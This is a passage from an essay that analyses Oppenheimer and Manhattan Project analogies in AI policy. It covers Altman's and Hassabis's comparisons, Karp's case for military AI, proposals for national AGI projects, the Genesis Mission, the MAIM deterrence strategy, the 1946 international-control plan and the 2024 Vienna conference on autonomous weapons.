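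This proposal combines the claims about stakes, inevitability and control, and the last two are in tension. The founders argue that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Even a global surveillance regime might fail to prevent it, they say. Yet their agency would have to find every large project in the world, partly by tracking computing power and energy, and a ban would need much of the same capability. They could reply that developers will accept inspection more readily than prohibition, since inspection leaves them the benefits. This is plausible, but these incentives would make a halt hard to agree on rather than technically impossible, and Oppenheimer asked for no more bombs even though he thought the bomb was inevitable.

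Altman wrote on Twitter in July 2023 that he had hoped Nolan's *Oppenheimer* would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark. He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founding, had managed this for start-up founders. He treated Oppenheimer's life as a chance to recruit, and his response had nothing to do with control or any of the five claims here. The complaint has some merit, because *The Social Network* is hardly flattering about its hero, so a critical film can attract people to a profession. But Nolan had hoped to make his audience uneasy about what physicists did.

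Others soon cast Altman as Oppenheimer outright, as New York Magazine did in September with the headline *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). Altman told the magazine that he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that the government should run a project like OpenAI, a remark Pringle (2023) repeats in *Even OpenAI's Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he's become*. He was acknowledging the largest difference between his company and Los Alamos, which was a government project, but his sympathy did not commit him to any action.

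Altman compared AI to the atomic bomb again in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. This time he cited the scientists who watched the Trinity test and asked, in eWeek's account, "what have we done?" In Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, he adds that nobody can predict the future because human society is so complex. The comparison suggests huge stakes and some responsibility, but his emphasis on uncertainty weakens the suggestion of responsibility. The Trinity scientists knew what the device was for, though they were unsure how large the explosion would be and ran a betting pool on it.

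According to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, Altman also told Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's effects on society might lose control of its future. Oppenheimer had listed a very similar argument in 1945, that the bomb was safest in American hands. He accepted it as a reason for having built the weapon, but not as a justification for what came next. He objected to President Truman's "insistent note of unilateral responsibility" because Americans were 140 million people in a world of two billion. This objection applies even more strongly to a company.

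Comparisons made in 2026 have been less gloomy. Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026) describes a rod of depleted uranium standing on Altman's desk. In *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, a repost of the same profile, Altman says of the rod that a big discovery in physics can "unlock basically unlimited energy". His remark is about the energy from fission, not the bomb. Oppenheimer was confident that peaceful uses would come, but he said that people who called them the real importance of atomic energy were trying to "wiggle out" of the crisis.

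Around the start of October, a Vanity Fair reporter told Altman that if this was the Manhattan Project, he was Oppenheimer. Altman replied that AI was the joint work of brilliant scientists and engineers, then added that he did not want to show false modesty, according to Ifeng's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese digest of the American coverage. His description of joint work is accurate for both projects, and it also spreads the responsibility among many people. His remark about false modesty then reclaims some of the credit for himself.

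### Hassabis and the CERN model

Hassabis prefers the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It belongs to its member states, twelve of which founded it in 1954. He told the Guardian in October 2023 that he would like to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. By early 2025 he had expanded this idea into a CERN for AGI itself, where researchers from many countries would work together on the last and most dangerous steps. An agency like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a kind of technical United Nations would decide how to use the results. He and Altman agree on international inspection but differ more over who should build AGI.

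When TIME asked Hassabis that April whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he said he worried about such scenarios all the time and did not sleep much. He thought the leaders of AI carried a lot of responsibility, probably too much, and wanted new institutions to take on some of it. Altman's comparisons emphasize stakes and inevitability most, while Hassabis talked first about responsibility and then immediately about control.

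Hassabis has long held some version of this view. In *How to think about the AI gods*, which distils the journalist Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, VandeHei (2026) says Hassabis believed that a laboratory under scientists and world leaders would develop modern AI and show the public its work only after solving the big problems. VandeHei calls him "probably the most tortured" of the three leading AI executives, a scientist who has to sprint in a race he did not want. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer with it first.

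The CERN model is closer to Oppenheimer's own ideas than it looks. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos and later defended Oppenheimer at his security hearing, proposed shared European laboratories to UNESCO in 1950. François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped found CERN, traced the idea partly to conversations with Oppenheimer. In his speech of November 1945, Oppenheimer called for a joint commission and a compulsory exchange of scientists, an arrangement much closer to CERN with inspectors than to Los Alamos, where his audience worked. Someone who wants to follow Oppenheimer therefore has to choose between the wartime laboratory he ran and the international arrangement he later asked for.

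### Secrecy, ownership, purpose and speed

The two models differ most plainly on secrecy. The Manhattan Project hid its existence from the public, and most of its workers did not know what they were making. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to make its results generally available. CERN can do this safely because nobody can build a weapon from a paper on the Higgs boson. A CERN for AGI that published everything would give its most dangerous methods to anyone with enough computers. The laboratory Hassabis had imagined would show its work only at the end, so it would be owned by governments, as CERN is, but operate under something like the secrecy of Los Alamos.

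Neither company fits either model here. OpenAI releases its systems to the public quickly but keeps secret how it builds them, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training data. Google DeepMind was closer to CERN when it released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a free database of its predictions. AlphaFold won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to hold back some AI papers for six months to protect its competitive position, whereas the Manhattan Project restricted publication for military reasons.

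Both companies are privately owned, unlike the two historical models, which are public. Peggy Noonan based her October 2026 Wall Street Journal column, *Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer*, on this difference. According to Ifeng's summary, she argued that the US government started and supervised the bomb under the pressure of war, while private companies now race ahead knowing the risks. She thought Altman was more like Frankenstein, except that Frankenstein was not competing with the laboratory next door for the richest stock market listing. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble.

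Altman's original plan might have answered some of this criticism, since the technology was to belong to the world. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a later message proposing a small elite team overseen by five people, including Musk and Altman. Musk agreed, but now accuses Altman of turning OpenAI into a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. VandeHei describes the company as a former non-profit heading for a stock market listing. Hassabis gave up independence earlier, when he sold DeepMind to Google, and by VandeHei's account the arrangement suffocated him. His proposed CERN would take the final stage of AI away from companies like his own. He gives up little by proposing it while no government takes it up, but it does run against his employer's interests.

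The Manhattan Project's purpose was to produce a usable weapon before Germany did, so it had a clear end point. CERN has none, because its purpose is research. In her next column, a week later, Noonan complained that AI's makers had never declared an objective comparable to winning the war and were building it "because we can". Altman's 2019 paraphrase had expressed the same idea, but Noonan meant it as an accusation. The accusation is slightly unfair, since OpenAI said in 2023 that AI will lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be too difficult. But a much better world has no clear end point, and the difficulty of stopping is hardly a purpose. Hassabis's hopes for science are easier to picture, and AlphaFold is an example of what he has in mind, although his company also sells a chatbot.

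The choice of model has its largest practical consequences for speed. The Manhattan Project took just under three years from its founding to Trinity, whereas CERN approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. An international AI laboratory could take its time only if the fastest companies joined it or governments held them back, so Hassabis's model depends on the inspectors that he and Altman both want. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman now says safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'* (Parks, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI can become relative to people. This resembles the yearly cap of 2023, but the limit is now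 relative to human ability instead of the previous year's AI.

Altman has moved away from the idea of one central project. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises an August interview in which he named two great fears, that people lose control of AI and that in trying to prevent this they concentrate power in too few hands. In October he argued against a single superintelligence in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). The worry about concentrated power applies equally to a CERN for AGI, the joint government project that OpenAI floated in 2023, and the Manhattan Project for AI that Altman proposed to Musk. It would also have applied to Oppenheimer's joint commission, which was to hold powers that nobody else had. Oppenheimer accepted that monopoly because he foresaw an arms race as the alternative.

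In the August interview Altman also argued that developers make AI safer by releasing it, reporting what goes wrong and correcting it, and that working out the consequences inside a closed laboratory is a poor substitute. He cited ChatGPT's record with a billion users. Part of the 1945 speech supports him. Oppenheimer said the bomb had arrived so suddenly that "there was no opportunity for the edges to be worn off", and gradual release gives people time to find and fix problems. This works for harms that appear while they are still small, such as fraud or bad advice, and ChatGPT's record is evidence about those. Hassabis's instinct to keep powerful systems in the laboratory until researchers understand them suits the larger dangers better, provided the laboratory can contain those systems. On Cheeky Pint, Altman described sandboxing, or confining a model to a closed environment, as an unsolved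 problem for systems more capable than people.

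## The comparison as a reason to build: Palantir and the calls for a national AI project

Altman pitched his Manhattan Project for AI as a private venture. Others have used the same history to argue that engineers should build weapons for the government, or that the government should run the whole effort. They accept that AI may be as dangerous as the atomic bomb, and conclude that the United States should get it first.

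### Karp's argument for AI weapons

Alexander Karp runs Palantir, whose software American and allied agencies use to select targets, plan missions and study satellite images. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, his 2023 essay for the New York Times, Karp mostly urged Americans to build military AI without delay. He quoted both halves of the "technically sweet" remark and the 1947 line about physicists who had known sin. He allowed that fears about AI were "not unjustified", and he wanted guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, air traffic control or defence networks. But he called the idea of halting development misguided.

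Karp started from the claim that America's adversaries "will proceed" whatever Americans decide. He argued that lasting peace often depends on a credible threat of war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear strategy, had similarly written that the power to hurt is bargaining power. Karp thought that in this century the threat would depend on software, so engineers who refused military work were weakening the peace they enjoyed. He had in mind the Google employees who protested before the company decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract, and the Microsoft employees who objected to an army contract in 2019. He complained that such people will write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to the country.

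Karp is probably right that no rival would stop just because the United States did, but rivals might move more slowly. Oppenheimer believed that American success had brought the Soviet bomb forward. In *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Karp replies that AI weapons will exist in any case, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose. A critic in The Nation (2025) reads the book as support for a new arms race. Karp is unlikely to dispute that, since he says in his essay that one has begun. His reply answers people who want the United States to stop alone, but not a proposal that both sides stop together and inspect each other, which is roughly what Oppenheimer wanted for the bomb. Karp calls a credible threat the foundation of effective negotiation, but he never says in the essay what he would negotiate for.

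The book also credits American power with nearly a century without a war between great powers, and predicts that deterrence built on AI will replace the atomic kind. Nobody can tell how much of that peace came from the bomb and how much from luck, and the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly ended it in 1962. It is also doubtful that AI weapons would deter in the same way. Schelling argued, in a line Karp himself quotes, that an opponent has to anticipate the violence. Everyone saw in 1945 what an atomic bomb does, and an enemy can roughly count how many a country has, but it cannot see how good targeting software is until somebody uses it. Better software may still make an army strong enough to put off an attacker, but that is ordinary military strength, which did not prevent either world war. *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*, in Current Affairs, objects that Karp's foreign policy comes down to scaring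 people, and scared governments sometimes attack first.

Even if engineers owe their country something, that does not settle how they should meet that obligation. Karp's best answer, again from the book, is that if a Marine asks for a better rifle or better software, engineers should build it, while the country goes on debating whether to send the Marine anywhere. This is partly a democratic argument, since nobody elected Google's staff to set defence policy. But it leaves engineers roughly where Oppenheimer stood when he told his hearing "I did my job", and he had at least passed on his colleagues' objections to the secretary of war. A writer for Common Dreams was happy to unite around a common purpose, as Karp asks, but not if the purpose was to build killing machines more efficiently. Karp also sells this kind of software, as he acknowledges in the essay. He adds that the interests of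 Palantir and the country are "fundamentally aligned", a claim that would be more convincing from someone without a financial interest in it.

Karp ends with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which he attributes to the bomb's "raw power and strategic potential", but he leaves out Einstein's reason for writing it. The letter's closing paragraph was about Germany, which had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Karp's essay never mentions Germany or says which countries today's adversaries are. His reason to build therefore doesn't expire when one particular enemy is no longer a threat, because a country can always find adversaries of some kind.

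### From a forecast to an executive order

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, turned the comparison into a forecast. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and that the US government would start some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government would no more leave superintelligence to a start-up than it would have left the atomic bomb to one. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and AI companies to work for the government much as defence contractors do. He also expected a computing cluster that might cost a trillion dollars.

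Aschenbrenner mainly predicted a national project, but he also argued for one. He thought companies could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and that a country with a large enough lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment to make its systems safe. This is the best argument for a national project, because it justifies speed as a way to gain time for caution. It works only if the leading country knows how far ahead it is and is willing to use up its lead, and the Manhattan Project met neither condition. By late 2026 the US government had not taken over any of the leading AI companies, though the dates Aschenbrenner predicted had not yet passed.

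The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put it first among the key recommendations of its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress had created the 12-member commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Groves had secured the wartime equivalent, an AAA rating, within days of taking over the Manhattan Project. The recommendation includes no sum and nothing about making AGI safe. All 12 commissioners approved the report,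 including Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to Karp.

Congress has not created the programme, and the commission has since focused on other parts of the competition. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's use of data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models.

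President Donald Trump came closest to adopting the idea on 24 November 2025, when he signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and assigned it to the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories. But the order never mentions AGI. It directs the department to build a platform that combines federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models to speed up discoveries in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order created no new emergency powers, and everything in it depends on Congress providing the money.

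The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at its launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Energy Department announced its first $320 million in awards that December. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion, but it drew the money from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation while expecting total federal research funding to fall. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Joe Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should not become a substitute for those agencies' work. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The same article reports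 that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million.

Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress. He also wants a law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Groves did not have to win over most members of Congress, because they did not know what they were paying for. The Manhattan Project's share of American economic output, 0.4%, would be more than $120 billion today, many times what Genesis has.

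By October 2026 the Department of Energy had 297 first-year Genesis projects, and it uses the label "Super Intelligence" to promote them. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards announced that month, worth $159 million, including a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators. None of these is an attempt to build superintelligence. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Gil will find it harder to show that he has met that goal than Groves did to show, with the Trinity test, that the bomb worked.

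Some politicians who believe the United States is in an AI race with China do not want a Manhattan Project to win it. Representative Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the outcome depends on "smart policy, not government control". Government control was the main difference between the Manhattan Project and ordinary research, so without it the comparison is mostly about urgency.

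### Why a rival might sabotage the project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, directly challenged the commission's idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three agree that superintelligence would be the most precarious development since the nuclear bomb, but they doubt that rivals would stand by while a country openly raced to build it.

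A rival would fear that the Americans might lose control of a superintelligent system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate the rival. Both fears give the rival a reason to act while it still can. It might secretly degrade the system's training, attack the project's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A project that Congress debated and funded in public would give a rival plenty of warning, whereas Germany could not have attacked Los Alamos, which was secret and out of reach.

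They cite as precedents the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that people considered such attacks but not that states would carry them out. Sabotage did take place in the Second World War, when Norwegian commandos blew up equipment in February 1943 at Vemork, a plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments. American bombers hit the plant that November, and three months later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. But the attackers were already at war with Germany and had little to lose, whereas a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas could start a war.

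Hendrycks and his two colleagues want to make the stand-off stable instead of trying to win it. Governments would tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They would also track advanced chips, much as they track uranium, to keep them from terrorists, and would protect trained models from theft. Countries would still compete by making their own chips and adopting AI weapons. The three largely agree with Karp on weapons, but they oppose a bid for a monopoly on power.

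Their plan depends on states recognising a dangerous project in time, which is a serious weakness. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack in response to research, which is harder to detect than the nuclear strike that nuclear deterrence threatens to avenge. The decisive advance might be a software improvement that no satellite could photograph. A state might overlook it, or might bomb a data centre that was doing nothing unusual. Sabotage would also mostly just delay a project, since the owner can rebuild. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues ask how China would react to the announcement of an American project, which the commission's recommendation does not address.

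### The German bomb and the premise of a race

Karp, Aschenbrenner, the commissioners and Trump all assume that the United States is in a race. The atomic scientists also assumed this, and they were wrong for most of the Manhattan Project.

Their fear was reasonable at first. Germans had discovered fission, the German army set up a uranium programme in 1939, and its physicists included Werner Heisenberg, one of the best in the world. But early in 1942, months before the Manhattan Project began, the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was surprised at how little money the physicists wanted. From then on the physicists worked mainly on a reactor, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

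Aschenbrenner uses one part of this story to argue that AI companies should guard their discoveries. A reactor of this kind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurements suggested that graphite was unsuitable, so the programme depended on scarce heavy water. However, some German researchers realised that impurities had spoiled the measurements, and the army still judged heavy water more practical, which makes the lesson less clear. Secrecy also worked against the Allies, who had to assume the worst about Germany's hidden work.

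Groves had sent a mission code-named Alsos, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head, to follow the advancing armies and look for evidence of a German bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. By his own later account, Goudsmit told an army officer that this was wonderful, since the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

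Work at Los Alamos did not slow down, and nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop it. Most of the scientists there never heard what Goudsmit had found, and only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left because the Germans had no bomb. The committee that oversaw the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible target in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves could also argue that the Strasbourg papers were not conclusive, and he remained cautious until Alsos captured the last German reactor in April 1945. These reasons to continue were different from the one that had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos.

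The premise is stronger today in one respect, because the developers of many Chinese models release them and anyone can find out how good they are. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that near-frontier performance is one reason American businesses adopt these models. But a capable competitor is not necessarily racing for superintelligence. The report describes a Chinese strategy of giving models away to make other countries dependent on them, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. A Manhattan Project for AGI would do little about that kind of competition. China could also have a secret project with larger aims, and Hinton's worry that nobody would be able to tell applies here. The uncertainty is like that of 1942, when it was sensible to prepare for a German bomb but a mistake to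 treat one as a fact.

The Soviet Union, America's wartime ally, was the second country to build an atomic bomb. Its first bomb closely copied the plutonium design tested at Trinity, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. The House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which suggests that American work is again helping a competitor. Aschenbrenner would answer that this calls for better security, and it probably does. But Los Alamos was a fenced army site where censors read the mail, and Fuchs still passed on the design during his almost two years there.

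## The 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons

Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, invoked Oppenheimer to urge governments to restrict AI weapons, nine months after Karp had invoked him to urge engineers to build them. Schallenberg was opening a conference on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Austria hosted the conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024 to build support for a treaty. *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, published by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that 144 states and more than 1,000 people took part, making it the largest gathering on the subject outside the United Nations.

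### Schallenberg's speech and the chair's summary

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists the foreign ministers of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone among the speakers. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also spoke. The United States, Russia and China made statements. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and invested early in DeepMind, gave the keynote speech. He was the closest to an AI developer among the opening speakers, and he warned that "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity" (Tirone, 2024, *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes*).

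Schallenberg said that politics was lagging behind rapidly advancing technology. "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" he said, calling for international rules to keep weapons under human control. At the least, he said, people rather than machines should decide who lives and dies. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, quotes him as adding that "the preventative window for such action is closing". He said such weapons might soon spread across a "ring of fire" from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel.

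Austria reworded the phrase in its chair's summary at the end of the conference. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the summary describes an Oppenheimer moment in which geopolitical tensions threaten to lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". Schallenberg had blamed slow politicians, but in the summary Austria blamed rivalry between states. The history of the bomb fits the second explanation better, because governments acted quickly in 1946 and still failed to control it.

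Schallenberg used the Oppenheimer analogy to claim that the stakes are enormous and that someone must now control the technology, which are two of the five claims people make with it. He was not talking about a scientist's conscience. His comparison was to Oppenheimer as an adviser in 1946, when he helped write the first serious plan for international control.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. Acheson turned to a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Oppenheimer, the only physicist on the board, taught the others the science and supplied the central idea. The government published their work that March as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

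The consultants thought that a ban enforced by inspectors would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions, and every country would suspect its rivals of cheating. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Inspectors would then only have to find unauthorised mines and plants, without judging their purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

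President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Oppenheimer later said this was the day he gave up hope. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, which he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

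Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and hand over control of its uranium while America still had bombs, while Gromyko wanted America to give up its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet consent.

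A more generous offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

Governments later agreed on limits on nuclear weapons. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most other countries to not acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The world's stockpile still grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s before falling to roughly 12,000 today. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range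 weapons, expired in February 2026.

This record partly supports Schallenberg's urgency, but it gives more support to pessimism about what early action can achieve. Once the Soviet Union had a bomb in 1949, no government could realistically offer to abolish the weapon, and later treaties only managed an arms race that the planners of 1946 had hoped to prevent. But in June 1946 only one country had atomic bombs. It had fewer than a dozen, everyone knew what they did, and it was proposing to give them up. Even under these favorable conditions, diplomacy failed within months because neither power trusted the other. The later treaties also count against the idea that a window closes for good, because governments still reached agreements, though they came late and covered less.

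Schallenberg's image of a closing window fits 1944 better than 1946. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was built, because telling it afterwards would look like a threat. Churchill was hostile when Bohr put the case to him, and that September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched. Nobody can say whether Bohr's idea would have worked, particularly as Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. Still, his advice is the best historical support for Schallenberg's argument, because it concerned a weapon that no army yet had.

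### Weapons without a uranium mine

Schallenberg's use of the analogy avoids one objection to applying it to AI in general. LeCun argued that engineers designed the bomb to destroy and AI to help, but autonomous weapons are also designed to destroy.

The analogy is less useful as a guide to what governments should do. The consultants of 1946 could base their plan on uranium, which is scarce and which only large plants can turn into bomb material, but autonomous weapons have no such ingredient. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who organised the conference, told Tirone that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" because the subject is a combination of technologies with civilian uses rather than a single weapon. He suggested that countries might have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law for now. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco,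 said that students with a 3D printer and basic programming skills can now make drones that could cause widespread casualties. He expected governments to write new rules once such weapons reached terrorists.

Checking compliance would also be harder. A drone that waits for a person's approval often differs from one that does not only in its software, which the owner can change after inspectors leave. Most proposals therefore resemble the laws of war more than the 1946 plan. They would set rules for how armies use autonomous weapons and ban some kinds outright, without putting factories under a world authority.

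Schallenberg's claim that prevention was still possible also needs qualification. Since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun, the Phalanx, that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person choosing each target, so autonomous weapons in the broad sense are decades old. The dispute is over weapons that hunt people or vehicles over a wide area. In April 2024, according to Dawn, most of these were still ideas or prototypes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 activists were saying armies had used drones able to strike independently in a few cases but had not deployed them widely. If that is right, some time for prevention remains, but less than in 2024.

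Such a gradual spread may make a treaty harder to reach. An army can give its drones a little more independence every few months, so there may never be an event like the bombing of Hiroshima, after which everyone agrees that a new kind of weapon exists.

Hinton and Altman were describing technology they had helped to build, while Schallenberg spoke for a small neutral country that leads in neither AI nor arms. That makes him more believable than an executive who invokes Oppenheimer while selling the product, but he also had little to give up. In 1946 the United States, which had the atomic bomb, proposed international control of it, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have one, refused. At Vienna most of the pressure for a treaty came from countries without the most advanced weapons, and the leading military powers resisted. A company can refuse to let armies use its models in fully autonomous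 weapons, as Anthropic later did, but only governments can bind one another by treaty.

The ban on blinding lasers, which diplomats agreed in Vienna in 1995 before any army regularly used such weapons, is a closer precedent than the Baruch Plan. It shows that governments, including the major powers, can agree to prohibit a weapon in advance. But armies gave up little, since they had other ways to disable an enemy and could keep their lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful to nearly every branch of an army, especially when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

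### The case for a treaty and the case against

The blinding laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Many favour a two-tier approach, which Klare describes as a ban on systems that people cannot keep under persistent control and strict rules for all others. But the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a protocol.

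Most states at Vienna wanted a binding treaty, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa. Supporters argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when, and a court may struggle to hold anyone responsible if the weapon kills civilians. Many also object on principle to a machine choosing to kill a person, however accurate it is. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "a dead end". He wanted the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty because no single state can block a vote there.

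The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Turkey preferred to keep the discussion in the CCW. The United States argues that existing law already covers these weapons. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon they use, so using a machine that cannot meet those standards is illegal. The US government also sees legitimate uses for autonomy, and in 2023 issued a voluntary declaration calling for a responsible human chain of command. Russia makes a similar argument about existing law and adds that any outcome must take account of states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

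The legal argument has some merit, but it is a poor reason to refuse a treaty. If the law already forbids the worst weapons, a treaty that names them would add few restrictions on a law-abiding army and would help everyone agree on what the law means. Karp's point that adversaries will proceed anyway is a better argument against a treaty. A binding rule that is hard to verify would restrain governments that obey it more than those that cheat. The United States raised the same objection to Gromyko's proposal in 1946.

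### From Vienna to Geneva

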